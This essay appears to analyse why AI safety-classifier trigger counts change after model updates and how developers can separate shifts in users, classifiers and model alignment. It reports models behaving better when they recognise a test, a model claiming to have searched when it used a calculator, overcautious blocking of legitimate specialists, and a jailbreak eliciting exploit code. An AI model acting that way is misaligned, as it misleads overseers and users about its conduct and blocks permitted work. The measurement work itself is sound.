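That is five times the total refusal rate of 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its later system. However, the comparison mixes two generations of classifier. The 2025 classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic, so the same shift would raise that figure by about two thirds, which is still far more than 9%.

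Few people ask a chatbot questions as hard as GPQA's, so the calculation describes an extreme shift. In a more realistic test from the same paper, Anthropic took 1,000 chemistry-related queries from *WildChat*, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model had not refused, about nine times the 0.38% on ordinary traffic. If 1% of ordinary traffic were replaced by chemistry questions like these, the classifiers would block about 8% more exchanges, so a modest increase in chemistry students could explain almost all of the developer's 9% increase.

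These were early classifiers, and the researchers found that larger ones generally misfired less on specialised questions while stopping as many jailbreaks. The 0.05% reported for the later system is an average over all traffic, so it doesn't show how often chemists get blocked. But at such a low overall rate, even a small gap between topics could produce a 9% rise in triggers. A 9% rise from about 0.05% is 0.0045 percentage points. If 1% of the traffic changes, the new requests have to trigger the classifier just 0.45 percentage points more often than the ones they replace. The gap between MMLU and GPQA could be a fiftieth of its 2025 size and still produce that rise.

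The mix of users seems to matter for later classifiers too. At the same setting, Anthropic's exchange classifier fired more than two and a half times as often on *WildChat* as on the company's own traffic. Some of that difference may come from the answers, because OpenAI's models wrote the ones in *WildChat*.

Tuning a classifier cautiously can make its trigger count depend more on who the users are. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around prohibited content, where a classifier also blocks some harmless requests and some with a low risk of misuse. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Most people never ask about topics in the margin, but a toxicologist or a penetration tester (someone a company pays to attack its systems) may do so all day.

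*It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news article from June 2026, quotes a bug report about Fable 5 by Mike Famulare of the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. The classifier seems to have switched him to the older model on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". That message is harmless, so the cause was probably something else about his setup or a fault in the classifier. His account triggered the classifier at least 20 times as often per session as the average, which Anthropic put at less than 5%. A few hundred new accounts like his would noticeably raise a developer's total number of triggers.

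### Why new users arrive with a new model

Changes in users are hard to separate from changes in the model because the two tend to happen at the same time, partly due to the publicity around a release. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" in the week it came out and being switched to a less capable model. Asking again shortly afterwards produced a normal answer. The writer was trying out a new release and probably wouldn't have asked an established model the same question that day.

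If many people test a release like this, triggers will rise at launch and fall once they lose interest. Averaging over 14 days before and after the update reduces random variation but will not remove this effect.

Access often changes too. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide and made it available to all users. A wider range of people could then trigger its classifiers, although the model's name stayed the same. A new model may also reach several subscription plans at once, as GPT-6.2 did, or have a different price. If the price is lower, it is cheaper to automate thousands of requests, whether for drug research or fraud.

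Users who can choose between models don't choose at random. Someone who wants help with an email may stay with the old model, while a chemist with a problem the old model couldn't solve has good reason to switch on the first day. So even if both models run side by side with the same classifier, the new one may have a higher trigger rate only because a larger share of its users are chemists. The developer can avoid this by assigning users to the models at random.

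Users' freedom to choose a model can also make triggers fall later. If Fable 5's classifiers keep switching a biologist to Opus 4.8, the biologist may start with Opus 4.8 instead. Fable 5 would then have fewer triggers, even though neither the model nor its classifiers had improved.

The next table shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. It splits the invented example's false triggers between ordinary and specialist exchanges, and assumes that the classifier is falsely triggered by 0.5% of specialist exchanges. That is about ten times the average rate, similar to the ratio Anthropic found for chemistry in 2025. After the update, specialists' share of traffic rises from 1% to 2%, and the share of attempts that the model gives harmful answers to falls from 10% to 8%.

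| Source of triggers | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exchanges (9.9 million, then 9.8 million) | 4,000 | 3,960 |
| Specialist exchanges (100,000, then 200,000) | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers (500, then 400), of which the classifier catches 90% | 450 | 360 |
| Total | 4,950 | 5,320 |

The total rises by 7.5% even though the model has become better at refusing. The classifier hasn't changed, and it still misfires on the same share of ordinary exchanges and the same share of specialist ones. A developer who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the model's alignment had weakened.

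### Can a developer blame the users?

If users make twice as many attempts to get harmful answers, and the model refuses the same share as before, the classifier has twice as many harmful answers to catch. The product has then become more dangerous, and the developer may need a better classifier or stricter checks on accounts. But the extra triggers aren't evidence that the model has become worse, because its refusal rate hasn't changed.

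The developer is also partly responsible for who its users are. If it advertises a model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, it should expect interest from both security engineers and criminals. A developer could estimate how a launch will affect attempted misuse in advance, similar to how the process-industry safety standard IEC 61511 recommends assessing changes to a plant. An update can therefore cause a rise in triggers without weakening the model's alignment.

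An influx of harmless specialists, by contrast, adds false triggers without adding harmful answers. These specialists get blocked or switched to a weaker model while doing legitimate work. If the developer responded by training the model to refuse more, it would probably make things worse for them without making anyone safer.

The sceptic has a better argument when users change because the model has changed. If a new model is easier to jailbreak, people who want prohibited answers will hear about it and try it, so the extra attempts partly result from weaker alignment. Suppose the pass-through rate in the invented example doubles from 10% to 20%, and this attracts enough people to double the number of attempts. Either change alone would add 450 true triggers a day. Together they add 1,350, because there are twice as many attempts and each is twice as likely to succeed. A developer who measured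 only the number of attempts would see it double and might blame users for the whole rise in triggers, even though the weaker model had attracted the extra attempts.

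## How can a change in the classifier raise triggers?

A developer can raise the trigger count without changing the model by lowering the classifier's threshold, rewriting its rules, retraining it or having it check more kinds of material. Even an unchanged classifier may fire more often after an update if it misclassifies text because of the new model's style. Classifier changes can shift the trigger count by far more than 9%. In August 2026, Anthropic cut one group of triggers on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in testing without renaming the model.

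### A lower threshold

A classifier typically gives each exchange a score and fires when the score passes a threshold. Changing the threshold can make the classifier fire more often on the same exchanges. Similarly, if a heater shuts down when gas pressure falls below a set level, and engineers raise that level, it will shut down more often on the same gas supply.

A very small drop in the threshold can be enough to raise triggers. Suppose the scores of harmless answers in the invented example follow a bell curve. With a false-positive rate of 0.045%, the threshold lies about 3.3 standard deviations above the average harmless score. Lowering it by less than 0.03 standard deviations raises that rate by a tenth, which adds 450 false triggers a day, or 9% of the total.

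The same move hardly improves detection. If the scores of harmful answers follow a curve of the same width, sensitivity rises from 90% to about 90.5%, so the classifier catches two more of the day's 500 harmful answers. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but nearly all the added triggers will still be false alarms whenever nearly all the exchanges close to the threshold are harmless.

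Developers may accept many false triggers to keep a safety margin around prohibited content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, so with a wide margin, what they unlock is still likely to be harmless. A developer who widened the margin after an update would see more triggers and probably let less harm through.

### New rules, retraining and wider coverage

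A change in the classifier's rules can turn a true positive into a false one. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 blocked requests to find software vulnerabilities, because both attackers and defenders make them. In September 2026, Anthropic began to allow these requests on Fable 5.1. A trigger on the same request would have been a true positive in August and a false positive in September. Reviewing a sample of triggers therefore makes two periods comparable only if the reviewers apply the same rules to both.

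Retraining can change a classifier's decisions even if the rules stay the same. If the developer adds examples of a new jailbreak to the training data, the classifier may also start to flag harmless requests that resemble it.

Triggers can rise because classifiers cover new topics. Before Fable 5, Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. Fable 5's classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry, offensive hacking in a broad sense, and distillation. Claude Opus 4.6 had no classifiers that blocked cybersecurity requests. A customer who moved from it to Fable 5 and sent the same requests could therefore see cybersecurity blocks for the first time.

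A classifier can also start checking more of the material around a request. The news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the cybersecurity checks on Claude Opus 5 cover more than the user's message. Text from a web search, connected tool, stored memory or file can also cause a fallback, even if the user has never seen it.

### A new style of writing

Some classifiers react to the form of a text as well as its subject. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns customers that encoded data can trigger the model's weapons classifiers. For example, git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program, resemble attempts to hide a request by encoding it. System prompts (a customer's standing instructions to the model) can also trigger the classifiers if they are long and contain intricate conditions.

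Anthropic's advice concerns what customers send, but the filters also check what the model writes. A new model that quotes commit hashes more often could therefore trigger an unchanged filter more often. Suppose a classifier wrongly fires on 0.2% of answers that contain a hash and 0.045% of other harmless answers. If the share of answers with a hash rises from 5% to 8%, a product with 10 million exchanges a day would have about 465 more false triggers, enough to explain the developer's 9% rise.

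In this case the update did cause the rise, but the model refuses harmful requests as reliably as before. The remedy is to retrain the classifier on the new model's writing.

### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it reported classifier triggers in less than 5% of sessions. Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" the next day and got a fallback, but the same question did not cause one later that week.

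Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier between the two attempts, but its timeline of those weeks includes neither a change to the biology classifier nor a new version of the model. The classifier may also have scored the question close to the threshold, so a small difference in context changed the result. Asking one question twice isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Late on 10 June, Anthropic also changed a different safeguard. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that users were not told about this, although the fallbacks in biology and cybersecurity were visible. After researchers protested, Anthropic said it would openly hand these requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

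This kind of change can raise a count of fallbacks even if the classifier fires as often as before. Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 3,000 exchanges a day in a product with 10 million. If the developer in the invented example had recorded only visible interventions, its total would rise 61%, from 4,950 to 7,950.

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic judged this a minor jailbreak because less capable models could do the same.

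Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. A developer's cybersecurity triggers could therefore have risen in July because the new classifier caught a jailbreak that the old one had missed, because it flagged more harmless coding requests, or both.

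In biology, triggers fell instead. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that biology fallbacks had fallen by 85%.

If the new classifier still caught all the harmful and dual-use requests in the test, those requests caused at most about 15 of the original 100 fallbacks. The other 85 or more came from requests that Anthropic had blocked only as a precaution.

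In September, however, Anthropic described the 85% differently, as the fall in how often the classifier fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Biology fallbacks as a whole could have fallen much less. Suppose 600 of 1,000 fallbacks came from elementary questions and 400 from professional research. Removing 85% of the 600 would leave 490 fallbacks, a fall of 51%.

Neither description shows how far the overall fallback rate fell, because Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5% covers several topics. If biology had caused half of all fallbacks, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would have lowered the total by about 42%.

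### Did the model itself change?

The model probably stayed the same from June to August. Anthropic attributes the changes in July and August to the classifiers, although it didn't explicitly say that the model's weights were the same when it announced the July return. Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* reports that the underlying model "hasn't fundamentally changed" and that the change was in the layer around it.

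Fable 5 and Mythos 5 provide firmer evidence, because Anthropic says they share an underlying model and should be similarly aligned. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* cites a report by the testing company Vals AI that Fable 5 refused almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The same model can therefore have a trigger rate close to 100% on cybersecurity questions in one product and close to zero in another.

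The 60% drop in cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because Anthropic changed the model, the rules and the classifier together. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Mythos 5. Anthropic's broader alignment audit found improvements on most measures. These improvements may have contributed to the drop, but Anthropic attributes it to the new safeguards and rules, and the similar refusal rates support this.

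A developer who sees an unexplained 9% rise in triggers should therefore check whether the classifier has changed before suspecting the model. In the invented example, the model would have to give harmful answers twice as often to raise triggers by 9%. Anthropic's biology update cut one group of triggers by a factor of more than six, and reversing the update would raise them by the same factor.

### When the classifier changes with the model

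With some safeguards, the developer can't keep the classifier fixed while updating the model. A probe, for example, is trained on one model's activations. If the next model has a different number of activations, the old probe can't run. If the number is the same, the probe will run, but its scores may be useless. After a light update, the old probe may still work fairly well, but the developer has to test this.

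A new probe also needs a new threshold, which affects the trigger count. Anthropic's cascade, described earlier, escalated about 5.5% of traffic from the probe to a second classifier. Suppose the developer of a similar system sets each new threshold so that the probe again escalates 5.5% of live traffic. The escalation rate then can't rise at first, even if the new model gives twice as many harmful answers.

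The developer could instead set the threshold so that the new probe catches 90% of a set of harmful examples, as the old one did. If the new probe is slightly less precise, it may have to escalate 6% of traffic to do this. Escalations would then rise by 9% even if the new model were as well aligned as the old one.

The same problem affects comparisons between products. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that cybersecurity fallbacks are less common on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. This doesn't show that Opus 5 is better aligned, because the two models have different activations, and Anthropic made Fable 5's safety margin unusually wide.

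With self-assessment, the model that holds the conversation also classifies it, so an update replaces both at once. The number of true flags changes as follows:

true flags after / true flags before = (harmful conversations after / before) × (share caught after / before)

Here a harmful conversation is one that contains a harmful request, whether or not the model refuses it. If true flags rise by 9%, an increase in the share caught from 78% to 85% would explain all of it, as calculated earlier. But if the new model is a worse judge and catches only 70%, the same 9% rise means there are about 21% more harmful conversations.

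False flags add more uncertainty. If 10 million conversations include 5,000 with harmful requests, a system that catches 78% of them produces 3,900 true flags. A false-positive rate of 1% adds almost 100,000 false ones. If that rate is 1.1% with the new model, total flags rise by nearly 10%, regardless of any change in the model's willingness to refuse.

Updating a model and its classifier together is like replacing a plant's controller and pressure gauge on the same day, with the new gauge marked in unknown units. Engineers could read the old and new gauges correctly and still not know whether the pressure had risen. An AI developer needs a measure that doesn't change with the model, such as a separate classifier that scores conversations from both versions.

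### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can't interpret a trend in triggers unless the developer also publishes which classifier it used. They need at least four pieces of information for each period.

| Information | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier version | Retraining can change which requests trigger the classifier | Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier misfired more on routine coding |
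| Threshold | A tiny change can add thousands of false triggers | A move of less than 0.03 standard deviations adds 9% in the invented example |
| Policy date | The rules determine which triggers are true | Anthropic allowed searches for software vulnerabilities from September 2026 |
| Unit of count | Sessions, requests, tasks and accounts give different rates | A session with ten triggers may count once or ten times |

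Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 was less than 5% of sessions. Before launch, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. The figures don't conflict, because one is a share of sessions and the other a share of tasks, and the index has a different mix of work from ordinary use.

A change in the unit that a classifier checks could produce a false trend. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that detect suspicious activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI planned to move in most cases from checking whole accounts to checking single requests. Suppose an account makes 200 requests in a day and three of them look suspicious. The log would contain 200 rerouted requests if the system reroutes everything from that account,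 but only three if it checks each request separately.

Even a count of requests may depend on a user's history. OpenAI explains in a help page on its additional safety checks that the message a user sees can depend on the account's recent activity as well as the request. The same question could trigger a check for one customer and not another. A developer with such a system would have to publish how long a period of past activity the system uses and whether that period has changed.

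Publishing exact rules and thresholds could help attackers look for gaps. A developer can avoid much of this risk by publishing a version number and the date of each change, and giving the threshold only to an outside auditor. Readers would then at least know which periods they can't compare directly.

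## How can a developer separate the three causes?

A developer can separate the three causes by measuring things that each cause would change differently. The easiest test is to have people review a few hundred triggers. Counting the model's refusals and running a fixed set of test prompts take somewhat more work, and replaying stored traffic takes far more computing. In the slowest test, the developer gives the new model to randomly chosen accounts while the rest keep the old one.

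### Reviewing a sample of triggers

Adjudication means carefully reviewing a sample of triggers to decide which were true. Suppose reviewers draw 200 triggers at random from the day before the update and 200 from the day after. In the invented example, 9.1% of triggers were true before the update, so the first sample should contain about 18 true ones. If the model now gives harmful answers twice as often, or users make twice as many attempts, the share of true triggers rises to 16.7%, or about 33 in the second sample. If the false-positive rate has risen by a tenth instead, the share falls to 8.3%, or about 17.

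The gap between 9.1% and 16.7% is about 2.3 standard errors, so it would rarely occur by chance. But a developer who acts only on gaps of about two standard errors or more would miss a real doubling more than a third of the time. With 400 triggers from each day, the developer would miss about one doubling in ten. It also helps to review some triggers every week, so that the developer already knows the usual true share when an update arrives.

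Reviewers should see the two samples mixed together, without dates, so that they don't expect more harm after the update. A few busy accounts can also distort a sample. If three accounts caused 600 of the 4,950 triggers, about 24 of the 200 reviewed would come from those three.

A higher true share means the classifier is catching more harmful answers. It doesn't show whether the model or the users caused them, and it leaves out harmful answers the classifier missed.

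### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers disagree about borderline cases, and a developer may use an AI model as the reviewer to save money. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of true triggers and wrongly marks 5% of false ones as true. This reviewer would mark 12.7% of the triggers as true before the update and 19.2% after it. The gap between the two would be 6.4 percentage points, or about 1.8 standard errors, instead of the 7.6 points that a reviewer who made no errors would find.

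The Rogan–Gladen estimator from the earlier calculation of harmful answers can correct for this. Rogan and Gladen derived it for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). With the reviewer's error rates in place of the classifier's, the true share is (12.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 9.1%, before the update and 16.7% after it. The correction restores the size of the gap but increases the standard error by the same factor, so the gap is still only 1.8 standard errors.

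The result becomes unstable if the reviewer is poor at telling true triggers from false ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces this to the denominator, which is the reviewer's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. If a reviewer recognised 30% of true triggers and wrongly marked 20% of false ones as true, the denominator would be 0.1, and a one-point error in the percentage marked true would cause a ten-point error in the result.

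Even with a good reviewer, the correction works much better on triggers than on all traffic, because harm is so rare in all traffic. Suppose the developer believes the reviewer's false-positive rate is 5%, but it is really 6%. Among the triggers, this raises the estimated harmful share from 9.1% to 10.2%. If the same reviewer assessed all 10 million exchanges, where only 0.005% of answers are harmful, the estimate would be too high by more than 200 times the true share.

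*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a less extreme case, in which 0.1% of content breaks the rules, the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, and about half of what it flags is acceptable. Measuring an error rate that low takes far more human-labelled items than the 200 or so that *Catching One in Five* suggests for calibrating its judge of transaction agents.

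When the correction gives a negative number, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces it with zero. A developer that did this for all its traffic could report zero harmful answers on a day when there were 500.

The correction is safer when applied only to a group in which real cases are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) applies it to police crash reports that a first filter selected because they might involve harm to a pregnancy. Reviewers found that about 78% of these were real cases. A classifier's triggers are also a filtered group, and in the invented example, real cases are about 1,800 times as common among them as in the traffic as a whole.

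The developer should also measure the reviewer's error rates again after the update. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that using one calibration for several models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them. That may not hold after an update, for example if the new model's style is harder for an AI reviewer to assess.

### Counting refusals

A developer can distinguish a weaker model from an increase in attempts by counting the model's refusals. On the ordinary day in the example, the model refuses 4,500 of 5,000 attempts. If it becomes weaker and gives harmful answers to 20% of them, refusals fall to 4,000. If users make twice as many attempts and the model stays the same, refusals rise to 9,000.

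| What changes | Triggers | True share of triggers | Attempts refused | Share of attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,950 | 9.1% | 4,500 | 90% |
| The model gives harmful answers to 20% of attempts instead of 10% | 5,400 | 16.7% | 4,000 | 80% |
| Users make twice as many attempts | 5,400 | 16.7% | 9,000 | 90% |
| The classifier's false-positive rate rises by a tenth | 5,400 | 8.3% | 4,500 | 90% |
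| More harmless specialists cause 450 extra false triggers | 5,400 | 8.3% | 4,500 | 90% |

The last two rows are identical, so the developer can't use adjudication and refusals to tell a changed classifier from an influx of chemists. A developer that has kept the old classifier can run it on the new day's exchanges. If the old classifier also fires about 5,400 times, the extra false triggers come from the users or the new model's way of writing, not from the classifier update.

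Several things may change at once. If every attempt ends in either a refusal or a harmful answer, the developer can estimate the number of attempts:

attempts = refused attempts + true triggers / sensitivity

For example, suppose there are 5,950 refusals and 945 true triggers, and the classifier's sensitivity is 90%. Then 945 / 0.9, or 1,050, attempts passed through the model, out of 5,950 + 1,050, or 7,000, in total. The pass-through rate is 15%, so both the users and the model have changed. This estimate is rough because the number of true triggers comes from a sample. If the developer reviews 200 triggers, the estimated pass-through rate would typically be off by two or three percentage points.

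To count refused attempts, the developer first has to find them among 10 million exchanges. It can do this with an input classifier that stays the same throughout and logs requests without blocking them.

Harmless requests can distort the result of this test. Suppose the input classifier also flags 5,000 harmless requests a day, and the old model refused a tenth of them. If the new model answers them all, the number of refusals falls by 500, as it would if the model's alignment had weakened. The developer therefore also has to review a sample of the old model's refusals and check how the new model responds to the same requests, since the new model may give a safe partial answer where the old one refused outright.

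### Running a fixed set of prompts

A developer can test the model more directly by giving the old and new versions the same harmful prompts with the outer layer off, so that the day's users and the classifier can't affect the result. With 200 prompts, a rise in the pass-through rate from 10% to 20% would mean about 40 harmful answers instead of 20, a gap of 2.8 standard errors. For a rise from 10% to 11%, it would take about 7,500 prompts to produce a gap of two standard errors, or fewer if the developer compares the two models prompt by prompt.

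OpenAI tests its models this way on a set of difficult examples from real traffic, built around cases that its existing models handled poorly. It warns that error rates on this set don't represent those in ordinary use.

Scores on a set of hard prompts can even be wrong about whether prohibited content will become more or less common in live use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's scores on such prompts with how often nine kinds of prohibited content appeared in ChatGPT, across three successive updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The scores correctly predicted whether the live rate would rise or fall in 16 of 27 cases, including seven of the 13 in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

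For example, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of the test prompts about violent wrongdoing, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5, but in ChatGPT such answers fell after the update from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism test prompts, but the rate in ChatGPT rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Some of these mismatches may come from changes in users, which affect the live rate but not a fixed set of prompts. However, when Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations from before each update, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the same 13 cases. The replay couldn't include new users either, so the choice of prompts probably causes many of the mismatches.

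Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. If a new version recognises tests more often than the previous one, running the same test on both may make the new version look better than it is.

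A fixed set also loses value if the developer trains its models on similar attacks. To guard against this, OpenAI used one attacker model to help produce training data and a different one to write half of the jailbreak prompts in its fixed set.

### Replaying stored traffic

In a replay, the developer has the old and new models answer the same real user requests. It can then run the old and new classifiers on each set of answers, which gives four combinations of model and classifier.

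Suppose a developer updates the model and the classifier on the same day, and triggers rise from 495 to 610 per million requests. Replaying requests from before the update gives these rates per million:

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 495 | 520 |
| New model | 540 | 570 |

In the replay, the old model and old classifier produce the same trigger rate as live traffic did before the update, which suggests the replay is realistic. With the new model and new classifier, the replay produces 570 triggers, so the two updates together account for 75 of the 115 extra triggers. The remaining 40 come from something the replay leaves out, such as a change in users.

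The model's share of the increase of 75 depends on which change the developer makes first. If the developer changes the model first, the rate rises by 45, to 540, and the new classifier then adds 30. If the developer changes the classifier first, the rate rises by 25, to 520, and the new model then adds 50. The model's share differs by five because the two changes reinforce each other. This could happen if the new classifier fires on a type of answer that only the new model gives.

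Demographers have a similar problem when they compare death rates. A country's death rate may rise because people of a given age die more often or because the population has become older. Kitagawa (1955) showed how to divide the difference between two death rates into the parts due to the death rates at each age and to the age mix. The method measures each change at the average of the two populations, so nobody has to choose which change to count first. In the replay, averaging attributes 47.5 extra triggers to the model and 27.5 to the classifier.

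The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends this kind of calculation to any number of factors, including rates that are the product of several factors. The number of true triggers is also a product, equal to attempts times the pass-through rate times the classifier's sensitivity. In the earlier case, where attempts and the pass-through rate both double, averaging assigns 675 of the 1,350 extra true triggers to each.

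Averaging divides the total consistently, but it can't account for the possibility that a weaker model attracts the extra attempts. A range of 45 to 50 for the model is also better to report than a single figure of 47.5, because the range shows how much the order matters.

Harmless users could account for all of the remaining 40. If the new classifier fires on 0.5% of specialists' requests, as assumed earlier, a rise in specialists' share of traffic from 1% to 1.9% would be enough to produce them.

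The developer can check this with one more replay, running requests from after the update through the new model and classifier. If that gives 600, for instance, 30 of the 40 come from the change in requests and 10 from differences between the replay and the real product.

The developer can measure the new classifier's effect on the old model's answers by running it on stored conversations, without generating anything. Measuring the new model's effect takes more compute because the model has to answer every request. In this example, replaying one million requests would be too few. If triggers were independent, a rise from 495 to 540 per million would be only 1.4 standard errors, compared with 4.4 for ten million requests. Even ten million would not reliably reveal the interaction of five per million.

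### OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has tested how well a replay predicts what happens after release. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut off each conversation after a user's message and had a newer model write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from prohibited sexual content to lying about using a tool. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to live conversations.

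They registered predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release. They later improved the replay and revised the predictions, but before looking at the live results.

The predictions were useful but imprecise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour actually occurred 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical prediction would be 15 or 6.7. An error that large would hide a 9% rise. A developer can estimate the change more accurately by comparing two replays from the same system, because many errors will affect both in the same way.

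Assuming that nothing would change also worked well. For GPT-5.4, the replay beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall on the main statistical measure. It helped more where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer to the live rate in eight of those 11 categories.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2. To find the causes of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and the real product. The researchers attribute these differences mostly to generating the replay responses in a different way, which they say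 they have since fixed.

A perfectly realistic replay would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5, so a developer who found 40 unexplained triggers per million shouldn't assume that users caused them all. But the remaining error of up to 2.5 times shows that a change in conversations alone can affect a single category by far more than 9%.

The study also gives a reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's use than between models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts while a model was in use, so users did not necessarily cause the variation.

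Rare behaviour is also hard to measure. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. In the invented example, harmful answers occur once in 20,000 messages, so a sample of 200,000 would contain only about ten. If that number doubled to 20, the increase would be less than two standard errors.

Outside researchers can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from *WildChat*. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also used the public conversations to identify which of two models misbehaved less, and were right in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

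### What a replay leaves out

A replayed conversation stops being realistic after the new model's first reply, because the user's next stored message responds to the old model. A user refused by the new model might instead have given up or rephrased the request. Williams and colleagues therefore generated only one response per conversation. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates, though this may not hold for jailbreaks that develop over many messages.

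Stored traffic also reflects who was using the old system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a replay leaves out work rejected before it entered the queue, and that sending tasks to a different model can change what people submit. A chemist who gave up on the old model after many refusals won't appear in its recent logs. OpenAI's ChatGPT sample also excluded Enterprise accounts, API customers and conversations with attached files, so it may have missed much of the specialist work that sets off classifiers.

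Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed. A developer also can't safely let an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems. OpenAI therefore had an AI model simulate the tools' responses in its Codex comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed, had each model produce a new final turn, and scored both turns with the same monitor, so a change of classifier can't explain why Astra received fewer serious flags.

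The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison on only the tasks where neither model showed this awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol at the second-highest severity level.

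The four-way comparison is impossible if the classifier is a probe, because a probe trained on one model's activations can't reliably score another's. The developer can measure the old model with the old probe and the new model with the new one, but not the other two combinations. A separate text classifier could show whether the answers had changed, but not how many of the extra triggers came from the new probe.

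### Giving the new model to random accounts

A randomised rollout can measure the model's effect on real users. The developer gives randomly chosen accounts the new model, leaves the others on the old one, and uses the same classifier for both. News, holidays and new jailbreaks then affect both groups. Unlike a replay, this comparison includes how people react to the new model's replies.

Many software companies already introduce updates gradually. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes canary deployment, in which a new model handles a small part of the traffic at first and a larger share if the early results are good. For a fair comparison, the developer also has to choose that small part at random, because volunteers for early access are likely to differ from other users.

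The developer should assign whole accounts, rather than single requests, to the old or new model. Otherwise, someone whose request the old model refused could try again and reach the new one. But a few very active accounts can then dominate a group. If half of all accounts in the invented example had the new model for two weeks, a rise from 495 to 540 triggers per million would be almost 12 standard errors if triggers were independent. If clustering within accounts made the variance 25 times as large, the rise would be 2.3 standard errors. With the same clustering and only 5% of accounts on the new model, it would be about one standard error. Counting accounts with at least one trigger, instead of all triggers, reduces the influence of the busiest users.

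If users can still switch models, chemists may again make up a larger share of the new model's users. The developer can avoid this bias by comparing users by the model they were originally assigned, even if they switched, but the measured effect will then be too small. If a fifth of the traffic in each group goes to the other model, the difference between the groups will be only 60% of the real effect, or 27 triggers per million instead of 45.

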